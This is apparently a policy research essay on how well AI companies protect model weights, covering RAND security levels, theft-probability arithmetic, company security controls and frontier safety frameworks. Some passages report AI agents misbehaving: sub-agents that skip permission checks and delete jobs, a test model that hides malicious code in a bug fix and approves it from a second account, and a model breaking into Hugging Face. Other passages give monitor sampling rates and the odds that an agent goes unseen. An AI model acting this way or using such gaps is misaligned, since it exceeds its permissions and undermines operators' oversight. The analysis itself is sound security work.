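RAND's definitions become more cautious towards the top of the scale. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. Even a system that fully met the SL5 definition would therefore not be guaranteed to stop these operations.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also agreed more readily on which measures to include than on which ones contribute most to security, so it is hard to say how much protection a company loses by leaving one out.

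RAND may have underestimated states. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and some techniques are presumably unknown even to them. RAND also mostly assumed that the thief is a foreign state acting in secret. A company will find its weights much harder to protect if its own government is prepared to use its powers at home. However, the OC3 scores describe the most able attacker in that class, so a typical criminal group would do worse.

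### Secrecy, tampering and ideas

RAND deliberately limited its study to theft, so its list of attack techniques leaves out poisoning the training data to make a model misbehave. Some of the security measures still help against sabotage. At SL3, for example, the company regularly compares its security software with a trusted master copy, which could expose tampering with that software. Other measures, such as limits on outgoing data, do not stop poisoned data from coming in.

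In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on SL5, argues that sabotage will become more tempting as AI systems take over AI research. If two countries are nearly level in that research, covert damage that slows one of them could decide the race. Thiergart also wants companies to treat their own AI models as possible insider threats. The insiders RAND considers are human employees, and it is unclear how well measures such as background checks and staff training would work on AI models.

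RAND's security levels measure protection against theft of model weights, so a company could meet the definition of SL3 and still have little protection against sabotage. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, describes the scale more broadly, as covering tampering as well as theft, and relays a *Financial Times* report that places OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

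The scale also doesn't cover the ideas behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND follow-up, defines a separate set of five levels for training methods and design know-how, using the same five classes of attacker. An important idea may fit into a few sentences, so an employee can reveal it in conversation, which no limit on data flow will prevent. A company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2, so the claim "we are at SL4" is incomplete unless the company says what it is protecting.

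### When attackers improve

The benchmark for a security level can become outdated while the level's definition still applies. SL3 means protection against whatever crime syndicates and insiders can do at the time, but its benchmark is a list of measures that experts thought sufficient in 2024. If attackers improve and a company's measures stay the same, the company can drop from SL3 to SL2.

AI is likely to make amateur attackers more dangerous than RAND's scores suggest. RAND gave amateurs a score of 1 for finding and using an unknown software flaw, and crime syndicates a 4. In May 2025 Thiergart reported that somebody had used OpenAI's o3 to find such a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws by April 2026. Once tools this good are available to someone with $1,000 and a few free days, the amateurs' score will be out of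 date, and attackers with an amateur's budget may be as dangerous as professionals were in 2024.

Some measures set time limits that could become too generous. At SL3, a company has seven days to install critical security updates on the systems that run its service. If attackers learn to use AI to turn a published fix into a working attack within hours, a week is far too long. Defenders can use the same AI tools to find and repair flaws first, so some systems may not drop to a lower level. RAND expected to revise the benchmarks, particularly the measures specific to AI, so a claim to have reached a level should include a date.

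### Compared with a checklist

A checklist standard sets out what an organisation must do, so an auditor can check whether the organisation has done it. An auditor can give a yes or no answer on whether staff use hardware security keys, but not on whether a company could withstand an attack by 100 skilled people working for a year. However, an organisation can satisfy every item on a checklist and still be insecure, because the list missed something or because somebody configured one system badly.

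RAND tried to combine some of the benefits of fixed security levels and flexible guidance. General guides such as the US government's Cybersecurity Framework have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND thought this reasonable when a breach mainly hurts the organisation itself, but less so when it endangers everyone else, because two companies can have very different ideas of what "secure" means. Its benchmarks are therefore more concrete, and at the higher levels they draw on existing government standards. RAND stresses, however, that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

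A company that says it is "at SL3" may therefore mean either that it has put the benchmark measures in place or that it could probably stop OC3 attackers. A company with unusual but effective defences might be able to stop these attackers without having all the benchmark measures. Another might seem to have the measures in place but still be vulnerable because it has forgotten about a copy of its weights. RAND suggests using the benchmark to see whether a company consistently falls short of what experts expect, which is sensible but leaves much to the assessor's judgement.

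Enforcing the scale as a rule takes more than a list of measures. RAND separately studied security rules in industries including nuclear, chemical and health care, and identified four essentials: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification, and enforcement. The five levels help with the security requirements, but any policy that cites them has to provide the other three.

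### Compared with a probability of theft

The safe capability ceiling depends on the chance that somebody steals the weights over some period, such as a year. A security level does not supply this number, because it leaves out how often attackers try. In a simple model, let *n* be the number of operations a year from attackers of class *k*, and *q* the chance that one of them succeeds. If the operations are independent, the chance of at least one theft in the year is

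P = 1 − Π (1 − qₖ)^nₖ

where Π means multiplying the terms for all five classes. Suppose a company at SL3 stops 95% of OC3 operations. With two such operations a year and no others, the chance of theft is about 10%. With 20 it is 64%. If the company faces two OC3 operations and also one OC4 operation that has an even chance of success, the figure is 55%.

These inputs are invented, and real operations are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and defenders learn from attempts they detect. But the example shows why two companies with identical defences can face very different risks. The level gives some information about *q* for attackers up to the matching class, little about *q* for stronger attackers, and none about *n*, which probably grows as the model becomes more valuable.

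A stated probability would be more useful for setting a ceiling but much harder to justify, because most state operations stay secret and there is no good record from which to estimate it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some forecasters have tried to quantify the impact of theft, but they chose to keep their own framework qualitative. A single figure such as 3% a year would suggest a precision that nobody has. A developer could still give a range along with its security level, and say which attackers it expects and how often. Outsiders could then challenge those assumptions, which they can't do if they know only the level.

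## How well weights are protected now and what stronger protection would take

The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic protect their weights at about SL3 or slightly below, which should stop most criminals but not a capable state. The newspaper cited two people familiar with security reviews of the companies. According to Faisal, Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews and said that RAND had done them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

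Anthropic has a point, since an outsider cannot see whether somebody has left a copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. But a reviewer who misses such things could easily rate a company too high. Other estimates are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, and *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most of them between SL2 and SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council staffer who has examined security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the *Financial Times* that neither is fully at SL3 (reported in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These estimates may draw on some of the same information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

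### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic's own documents point the same way. It protects its stronger models under a company standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is separate from RAND's SL3 despite the similar name. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, this standard is meant to protect weights against cybercriminals, hacktivists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. It excludes three kinds of attacker:

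- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, which can build new attacks from unknown software flaws
- "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

Because of the last exclusion, Anthropic's stated aim leaves out part of what SL3 requires. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop a disloyal employee with insider access, and many such employees would count as sophisticated under Anthropic's definition. This gap fits the description "just below SL3" and doesn't depend on what RAND was able to inspect.

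The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the weight security appendix in Anthropic's second Risk Report still excludes attacks by sophisticated insiders and by nation-states using new chains of unknown flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers. This gap also affects models that are never released to the public. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) points to a model, somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, that Anthropic will use only inside the company. Keeping the model internal removes the risk from outside users, but it could still be stolen, which thezvi thinks would be extremely bad.

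### Ten controls

Both Risk Reports list ten security controls. Three make it hard to log in as someone else. Employees prove their identity with hardware keys that don't work on fake login pages, only approved company devices can reach systems that hold weights, and those devices run only approved software.

Three more controls limit what someone can do after logging in. A second employee has to approve requests for access to weights. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The system also rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, so an attacker can't use stolen credentials to perform them from their own machines.

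The remaining four make it harder to find and take the weights. Anthropic separates its networks so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the next, and it blocks anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. It limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which makes copying several terabytes slow and easier to notice. It also collects logs centrally and searches them automatically for unusual activity.

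These controls would frustrate an outsider with a stolen password but do much less against an engineer who already has an approved laptop, a hardware key and a plausible reason to ask for access. For that engineer, the main obstacle is the second employee, who has to examine the request carefully. In a related kind of review, Anthropic's staff usually have to approve unfamiliar commands before its coding agent can run them. According to the February report, this review appears weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Anthropic thinks the likely reason is that almost none of the reviews turn up anything malicious.

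The list is hard to check against RAND's SL3 benchmark. The benchmark includes limits on how many people have access and regular screening of those people, and neither is among the ten controls. But Anthropic calls the ten its "notable" controls, so it may have others. In the August version, it also blacked out caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. Keeping weak points secret is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't tell how much protection the controls give.

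### Spies on the staff and agents on the network

AI companies have recently put more effort into guarding against spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* investigation which found that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walls off parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

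Anthropic has said publicly that people using false identities apply for its jobs. In a filing to US financial regulators before its stock market listing, it said it expected this to continue and warned that states or competitors might pressure employees. RAND's experts thought the strongest states would probably manage to plant a job candidate at a company with basic defences. Once hired into the right team, that person would be a sophisticated insider, a threat ASL-3 does not cover.

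Companies also have AI agents working inside their networks, and Anthropic does not monitor all of its own. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company did not log this employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete its own jobs and deleted others by mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. Staff might not have noticed if the agent had copied something instead.

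Anthropic uses AI models to review its agents' work afterwards, but its more thorough monitor reads only a sample. The sample covers a quarter of the potentially significant actions taken by the common coding agents, and 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. If the monitor sampled actions independently at the lower rate, there would be an 82% chance that it read none of an agent's 100 actions. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in February and March and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. To steal the weights, an agent that avoided the monitor would still have to get several terabytes past the limits on outgoing data.

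### Why theft is becoming harder to prevent

Anthropic's August appendix says protecting weights will get harder, partly because the company keeps adding computing power from several providers, whose security varies. In February, customers could already use Claude Opus 4.6 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as from Anthropic directly. If a developer keeps weights in four places, and the chance of theft from each is an independent 3% a year, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 11%. A thief needs only one copy, so improving security at the best-protected site helps little while another site remains weak.

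Another reason is that models are improving faster than defences. The attackers a company has to worry about are becoming more sophisticated faster than the company is learning to stop them.

The remaining reason is that tighter access controls make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. Stricter checks on customers, longer retention of their data and defences against distillation all make it harder to get unrestricted use of a model as a customer. The simple model of expected harm given earlier leaves out this effect, so it overstates the benefit of better access controls. In that example, halving the harm from outside users raised the most damage a developer could accept from a theft from 48 to 91, with the chance of theft fixed at 0.1%. If the tighter controls also raised the chance of theft to 0.5%, the limit would be only 67, and at about 1.1% the whole gain would disappear.

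The figures are invented, and I doubt the real effect is this large, because a state that wants the weights probably wants them regardless of the rules for customers. But the effect is still a reason to improve weight security before access controls or at the same time.

### The record of thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025, but AI companies have had several known intrusions. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI with the help of Claude. The small size of the team is notable, though a break-in of this kind may still be many steps away from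 the weights.

In another case, people gained unauthorised use of a model but did not get its weights. Contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its API, which let them query models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for about two weeks they could use Claude Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic did not learn of the breach until an outsider tipped it off, but then contained it within 90 minutes.

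A record of no known thefts is only limited evidence that the risk is low. Suppose five companies had each held weights worth stealing for three years, a total of 15 company-years, with no known thefts. Even if the chance of theft were 18% a year at each company, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no thefts in that time, so the record cannot confidently rule out a risk that high. This assumes that every theft becomes public. If only half do, a yearly chance of 36% fits the record equally well.

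Thefts by states are the least likely to become public. A state that copied a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the company might never notice or might prefer not to announce it. The absence of a confirmed theft is therefore better evidence that criminals haven't stolen weights than that states haven't, since criminals would probably try to sell the weights or demand a ransom.

### What SL5 would take

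Rosen told the *Financial Times* that stronger security would require companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict employees' access to sensitive information. Mehta notes that these measures could slow the development of new models. Researchers constantly download software, move data between machines and test changes on large models, and each of these takes longer if it requires a supervised transfer or someone's approval.

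Even a small delay can matter to a company in a race. If stronger security made research 10% slower, the company would fall about ten weeks behind in two years. Rivals without the same measures would gain those ten weeks, while preventing a theft would benefit everybody, including the rivals. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* calls these incentives misaligned and says government involvement is probably necessary to correct them. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, likewise thinks that AI companies could do a lot more and that the government should require it.

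The same piece estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development and massive investment. The SL5 task force that Thiergart co-leads has a shorter timetable. Its 2026 standard, which contains 43 controls in 10 families, has a target date of 2028 or 2029. On either timetable, a developer that starts only after training a model dangerous enough to need SL5 will be years too late, and would have to choose between keeping the model under weaker security and deleting it.

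Serving customers makes a model's weights especially hard to protect. RAND's SL5 benchmark exempts copies in production use from full isolation, because a public service needs to exchange text with its users. RAND followed this up in August 2026 with a design for secure inference data centres. A model used only by a company's own researchers could in principle do without the exemption, so a developer might reach a given level of protection sooner for an internal model than for a public one. However, the internal model is also the one its researchers most want to use freely.

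Government help could solve some problems that money alone cannot. Rosen argues that companies would benefit from classified assessments of the threat and from specialised expertise. An AI company can only guess how often foreign agencies try to break into its systems, whereas its government may know about some of the attempts. But a government that vets the staff, supplies the equipment and guards the building also gains more control over the model. Its help lowers the risk of theft but may raise the risk that the government itself uses the model to harm others.

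### Whether anyone can keep out a determined state

People who disagree about whether security can be "state-proof" often mean different things by the term. No system is certain to withstand every attack, so the standard has to be a probability. One demanding but limited standard is an 80 to 90% chance of withstanding a leading state's top-priority effort to steal the weights over two years.

That is equivalent to a 5 to 11% chance of theft per year while the effort lasts. If a state were certain to make such an effort, a developer with a tolerance of 1 could accept a harm from theft of between 5 and 10, compared with 20 in the earlier example, where the chance of theft was 5%. If the chance of such an effort were one in four, the developer could accept a harm of between 20 and 40. Security that is state-proof in this sense would therefore still not make it safe to build a model of unlimited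 capability.

Some people doubt that companies can achieve even this much. States steal one another's classified information fairly regularly, despite the vetting, guards and isolated networks that protect it. A private company using the same controls would not obviously do better.

Model weights are easier to protect than secret documents in some ways and harder in others. They are easier because a spy can memorise a document's main point or photograph it in seconds, but nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights, and a company can limit how fast data leaves the building. They are harder because a company earns money from its weights by running them all day for millions of strangers, while a government can lock a document away and show it to a dozen people.

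Anthropic's February report lists Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work that run in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Users need at least a Secret clearance and have to work from accredited networks. This suggests that a frontier developer can serve a narrow group of people under tight restrictions, but it doesn't show that AI companies have solved the problem of protecting weights. The most capable model Anthropic had adapted in this way was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it also sold to the public through ordinary cloud services, so a thief would have reason to target the commercial copy instead.

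I think the main disagreement is about how much a company is prepared to give up. An isolated model with a few hundred cleared users could plausibly meet the two-year standard after several years of work. A model with hundreds of millions of users, running on machines in many countries, seems much further from meeting it. Nobody can properly test either claim, because that would require a leading state to make a top-priority effort to steal the weights and then report the result.

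### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

AI systems are now good enough at hacking to affect these estimates. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. The two OpenAI models took over this network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in, and the models did original security research to get through. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

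The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. An AI company at SL3 limits outgoing data and has people looking for intruders, so the result does not show that these models could steal its weights. But $1,000, the budget RAND allows an amateur, would pay for five attempts at the median cost. This suggests RAND's low score for amateurs at finding unknown flaws is already out of date.

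*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in July that shows the same abilities outside a simulation. The institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs a model took action against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix and approving the change from a second account it controlled. Two-person approval works only if an attacker cannot act as both people, which is easier to ensure in a company that issues hardware keys than in a project anyone can join.

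Weaker attackers probably gain the most skill from AI. The strongest states already score 4 or 5 on most of RAND's attack techniques, so AI can do little to raise their chance of success with any one technique, but it can let them attack more often. RAND assumes that a standard operation by a leading cyber power takes up to 100 people. If AI agents did half of that work, a state could run twice as many operations with the same staff. Against a company that stops 95% of operations, going from two a year to four would raise the chance of theft in a given year from 10% to 19%.

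Defenders can use the same models, but for now this does not seem to be enough. A working draft on AI security policy by ekr (2026) concludes that attackers currently have the advantage and may keep it for some time, despite some progress on defence. One reason, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, is that expanding threat detection and putting countermeasures in place takes longer. In August, more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, 2026).

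AI companies are better placed to defend themselves than most of the organisations such warnings cover. They write much of their own software, while a hospital, for example, depends on old software that it cannot rewrite. They can also use their newest model to search for flaws months before anyone outside has a comparable one, and they can rely more on physical measures. Even a model that is excellent at finding software flaws cannot exploit them on a machine with no outside connection, unless somebody brings an infected device into the building. Progress in AI hacking therefore strengthens the case for the hardware limits and isolated networks of SL4 and SL5, which depend less on flawless software.

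How quickly attackers catch up depends partly on their access to capable models without safeguards. Few people can use GPT-6.2 Astra that way, as the institute did. But the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, and their users can remove the safeguards themselves. A company that is barely at SL3 now should expect criminal groups to have hacking tools of this quality within about a year, so it would need better defences to stay at SL3.

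## Rules that tie permitted capability to required security

Most AI companies' safety policies contain conditional promises. If a model reaches a capability threshold (a stated level of dangerous ability), the company will either have certain protections in place or stop training, using or releasing the model. Anthropic adopted an early policy of this kind in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, such company frameworks have since served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

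### How a rule becomes a ceiling

Suppose a policy sets three thresholds, A, B and C, in rising order of danger, and requires SL2 for A, SL3 for B and SL4 for C. A developer at SL3 may build models that pass A and B but has to stop short of C. In general, if each threshold *T* requires a security level *r*, a developer at level *S* has the ceiling

C(S) = min { Tⱼ : rⱼ > S }

which is the lowest threshold whose requirement the developer does not meet. This ceiling moves in steps. A company that improves its security a great deal without reaching SL4 gains no extra room, while one that just reaches SL4 can go straight on to the next threshold.

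Rules usually set separate capability thresholds for biology, hacking and AI research, but a model's abilities are all stored in the same weights. The whole model therefore needs the strictest security that any one ability requires, unless the developer can remove that ability, for instance by filtering the training data.

A written threshold approximates a ceiling based on expected harm. In the earlier example with a tolerance of 1, a 5% chance of theft allowed a model whose theft would cause a harm of 20. If attackers make two attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance of theft rises to almost 10% and the acceptable harm falls to about 10, but the written rule still permits 20 until someone revises it.

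A rule's effect on theft also depends on which activity it stops. A thief can take weights as soon as they exist, so a rule that only blocks release does nothing to prevent theft during training or internal use. Weight security has to be in place by the time the weights exist, while classifiers and account checks aren't needed until people are about to use the model.

### Anthropic's original promise to stop

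Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) applied the strict form of the rule. It required the ASL-3 security standard, which was meant to stop most attackers other than states targeting the company, once a model reached either of two capability thresholds. The first was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

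Anthropic set two higher thresholds. It required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by states, for models that could dramatically speed up AI development. It expected to require the same for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme.

If a model needed ASL-3 protection and Anthropic couldn't provide it at once, the company could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on a single-purpose isolated network. If those failed, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any other model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Once it met that standard, it could resume training even if the user safeguards required for release were unfinished.

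If Anthropic could not show that a model was comfortably below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. Its testers also had to assume that someone might steal the weights, so they had to test versions without trained refusals.

Anthropic left targeted state programmes out of the attackers ASL-3 must defend against because further tests were supposed to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. This makes sense for the lower weapons threshold, since a state programme already employs people who know more than a science graduate.

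The exclusion of insiders is harder to defend. Until May 2025 the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. Eight days after the change took effect, Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. It argued that the danger at this threshold came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. It added that few employees could steal the weights. But one of those few could post the weights online, giving everyone an unguarded model.

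### What Anthropic promises now

By early 2026, the higher capability thresholds were no longer far off. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate an entry-level researcher's work, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing that threshold would not have stopped the company, because it already had the required ASL-3 security. The next threshold would have stopped it, since that one requires security that can keep out a determined state, which no frontier developer has.

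Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It argued mainly that if one careful company paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

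The first row covers models that help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophe. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that using or stealing the model won't make individuals or small teams much more dangerous. For security, this calls for precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of software updates. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation continuously but doesn't guarantee it.

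The next row, on new weapons, has the clearest gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it has promised to do itself. The row covers weapons that could cause events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise need. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to advise governments on detection and response.

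The table has a separate row for sabotage by the AI itself, covering systems with enough autonomy and access to make a later catastrophe more likely. This row lists no weight security level. The recommended measures include monitoring, code review and limits on what the AI can access inside the company.

The last row covers automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at up to five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. The industry recommendation is again roughly SL4, along with controls that would stop even the chief executive from misusing the model. Anthropic's own plan includes "moonshot" security research projects and complete logs of its AI development, neither of which amounts to a promise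 of SL4.

The table has no row for cyber operations. Version 2.2 listed them only as something to keep studying, so Anthropic has never tied a required security level to this capability.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, but these depend on its competitors and cover only models that cross the automated research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If every rival with such a model has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good. It has made no commitment to delay if a close rival has weak safeguards, though it added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

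The change has still reduced trust in Anthropic somewhat. The Next Web reported that in November 2026 the organisers of a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the dropped commitment among their reasons.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, limited both the development and release of a model based on its risk rating, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA. OpenAI could develop a model further only if its rating after safeguards was "high" or lower.

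OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. High means a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical means a model creates a new kind of threat. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help with known threats, and Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

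OpenAI requires a set of security controls during the development of any model it rates High. If the rating is for biology or hacking, the model also needs safeguards against misuse before external release. A model rated High for hacking needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use as well. The security controls include strict limits on access, several layers of defence and regular outside audits. OpenAI doesn't say which class of attacker these controls should stop, so they are hard to match to a RAND level.

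Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of Critical models until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On paper, this is the strictest rule now in use at a leading company, because it applies to development whether or not the company plans to release the model.

OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

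In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. The changes it has described so far move checks earlier, from release to training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model had to pass one review before moving from research to staff use and another before release.

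### Google DeepMind and the European Union

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to RAND's scale most directly. It recommends SL2 for models that give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI progress, and SL4 for models that can fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams. Failing to meet the recommended level does not automatically stop training, but a model that has crossed a capability threshold needs an approved safety case, a structured argument that its risks are acceptable, before general release.

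DeepMind asks for the most protection where a theft could do most to help a rival catch up. A stolen model that is good at attacks is a dangerous tool, but a thief could use a stolen automated research team to build better models.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires companies that sign its safety chapter to set their own "security goal" instead of applying a fixed scale. The goal must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and take account of the model's current and expected capabilities. A company may not proceed with developing or using a model while it judges the risk unacceptable. The security commitment does not cover models less capable than one anybody can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing them.

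The code is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Rule | Threshold | Weight security | If the security is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 (until February 2026) | Helps people with basic training make weapons, or automates an entry-level researcher | ASL-3, against most non-state attackers | Interim protection; failing that, delete the weights and pause training of equal or stronger models |
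| Anthropic 2.2 | Substantially helps state weapons programmes, or dramatically speeds up AI development | ASL-4, against states (expected for weapons, a minimum for AI development) | No storage or release |
| Anthropic 3.4 | Helps people with basic training make known weapons | Own plan: at least ASL-3. Industry: precautions against opportunistic theft | No automatic stop |
| Anthropic 3.4 | Replaces top specialists in making new weapons | Own plan: at least ASL-3. Industry: roughly SL4 | No automatic stop |
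| Anthropic 3.4 | Could carry out catastrophic sabotage | No level given | No automatic stop |
| Anthropic 3.4 | Automates AI research | Own plan: security research and full logging. Industry: roughly SL4 | Delay only if clearly ahead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards |
| OpenAI 2025 | High | A list of controls, with no attacker named | Controls required during development |
| OpenAI 2025 | Critical | Left to be specified | Halt development until specified |
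| Google DeepMind 2025 | Serious help with biological or cyber attacks | SL2 recommended | No automatic stop; release needs a safety case |
| Google DeepMind 2025 | Speeds up AI progress substantially | SL3 recommended | As above |
| Google DeepMind 2025 | Fully automates AI research teams | SL4 recommended | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | Any model the law treats as a systemic risk | Enough to meet the company's own security goal | Do not proceed while the risk is unacceptable |

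### What a developer at SL3 may build

A developer fully at SL3 would probably have slightly better security than the leading companies have now. Under Anthropic's old policy, it could train and release models that help novices make weapons, provided that it had the matching user safeguards. It could not keep a model that substantially helped a state's weapons programme, even for internal research, because the limit applied to having the weights at all.

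Anthropic's current policy would not unconditionally forbid this developer from doing anything. The developer would fall short of the industry recommendation for new weapons and for automated research, and would have to explain in a public Risk Report why the benefits justified going ahead. For automated research, it would also have to delay if it was well ahead of everybody else.

DeepMind's recommendations would allow everything up to full automation of AI research. Under OpenAI's framework, the developer could probably build High models, since a company that can stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff should have most of the listed controls. It would have to stop at Critical until it had written a standard, and whether SL3 was enough would depend on what it wrote. The EU code also lets the developer define its own security goal. SL3 would meet that goal if it named only criminals and insiders,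 but not if it named foreign intelligence agencies.

The rules differ most over hacking. Suppose the developer's next model can break into well-protected networks without human help. OpenAI's framework classes the model as Critical and calls for development to halt. DeepMind's recommends SL2, which the developer exceeds, and Anthropic's has no threshold for this capability. The same model with the same security would therefore exceed OpenAI's limit but not the other two. The rules probably differ because the companies wrote them at different times and expected different dangers to arrive first. The companies presumably disagree less than their rules do about the harm a thief could do with the model.

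### When OpenAI rated a model Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It introduced stricter controls, including stronger protection and encryption of the weights, and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

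Another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned training run was still on hold and many Astra workloads remained paused. Smaller training runs continued.

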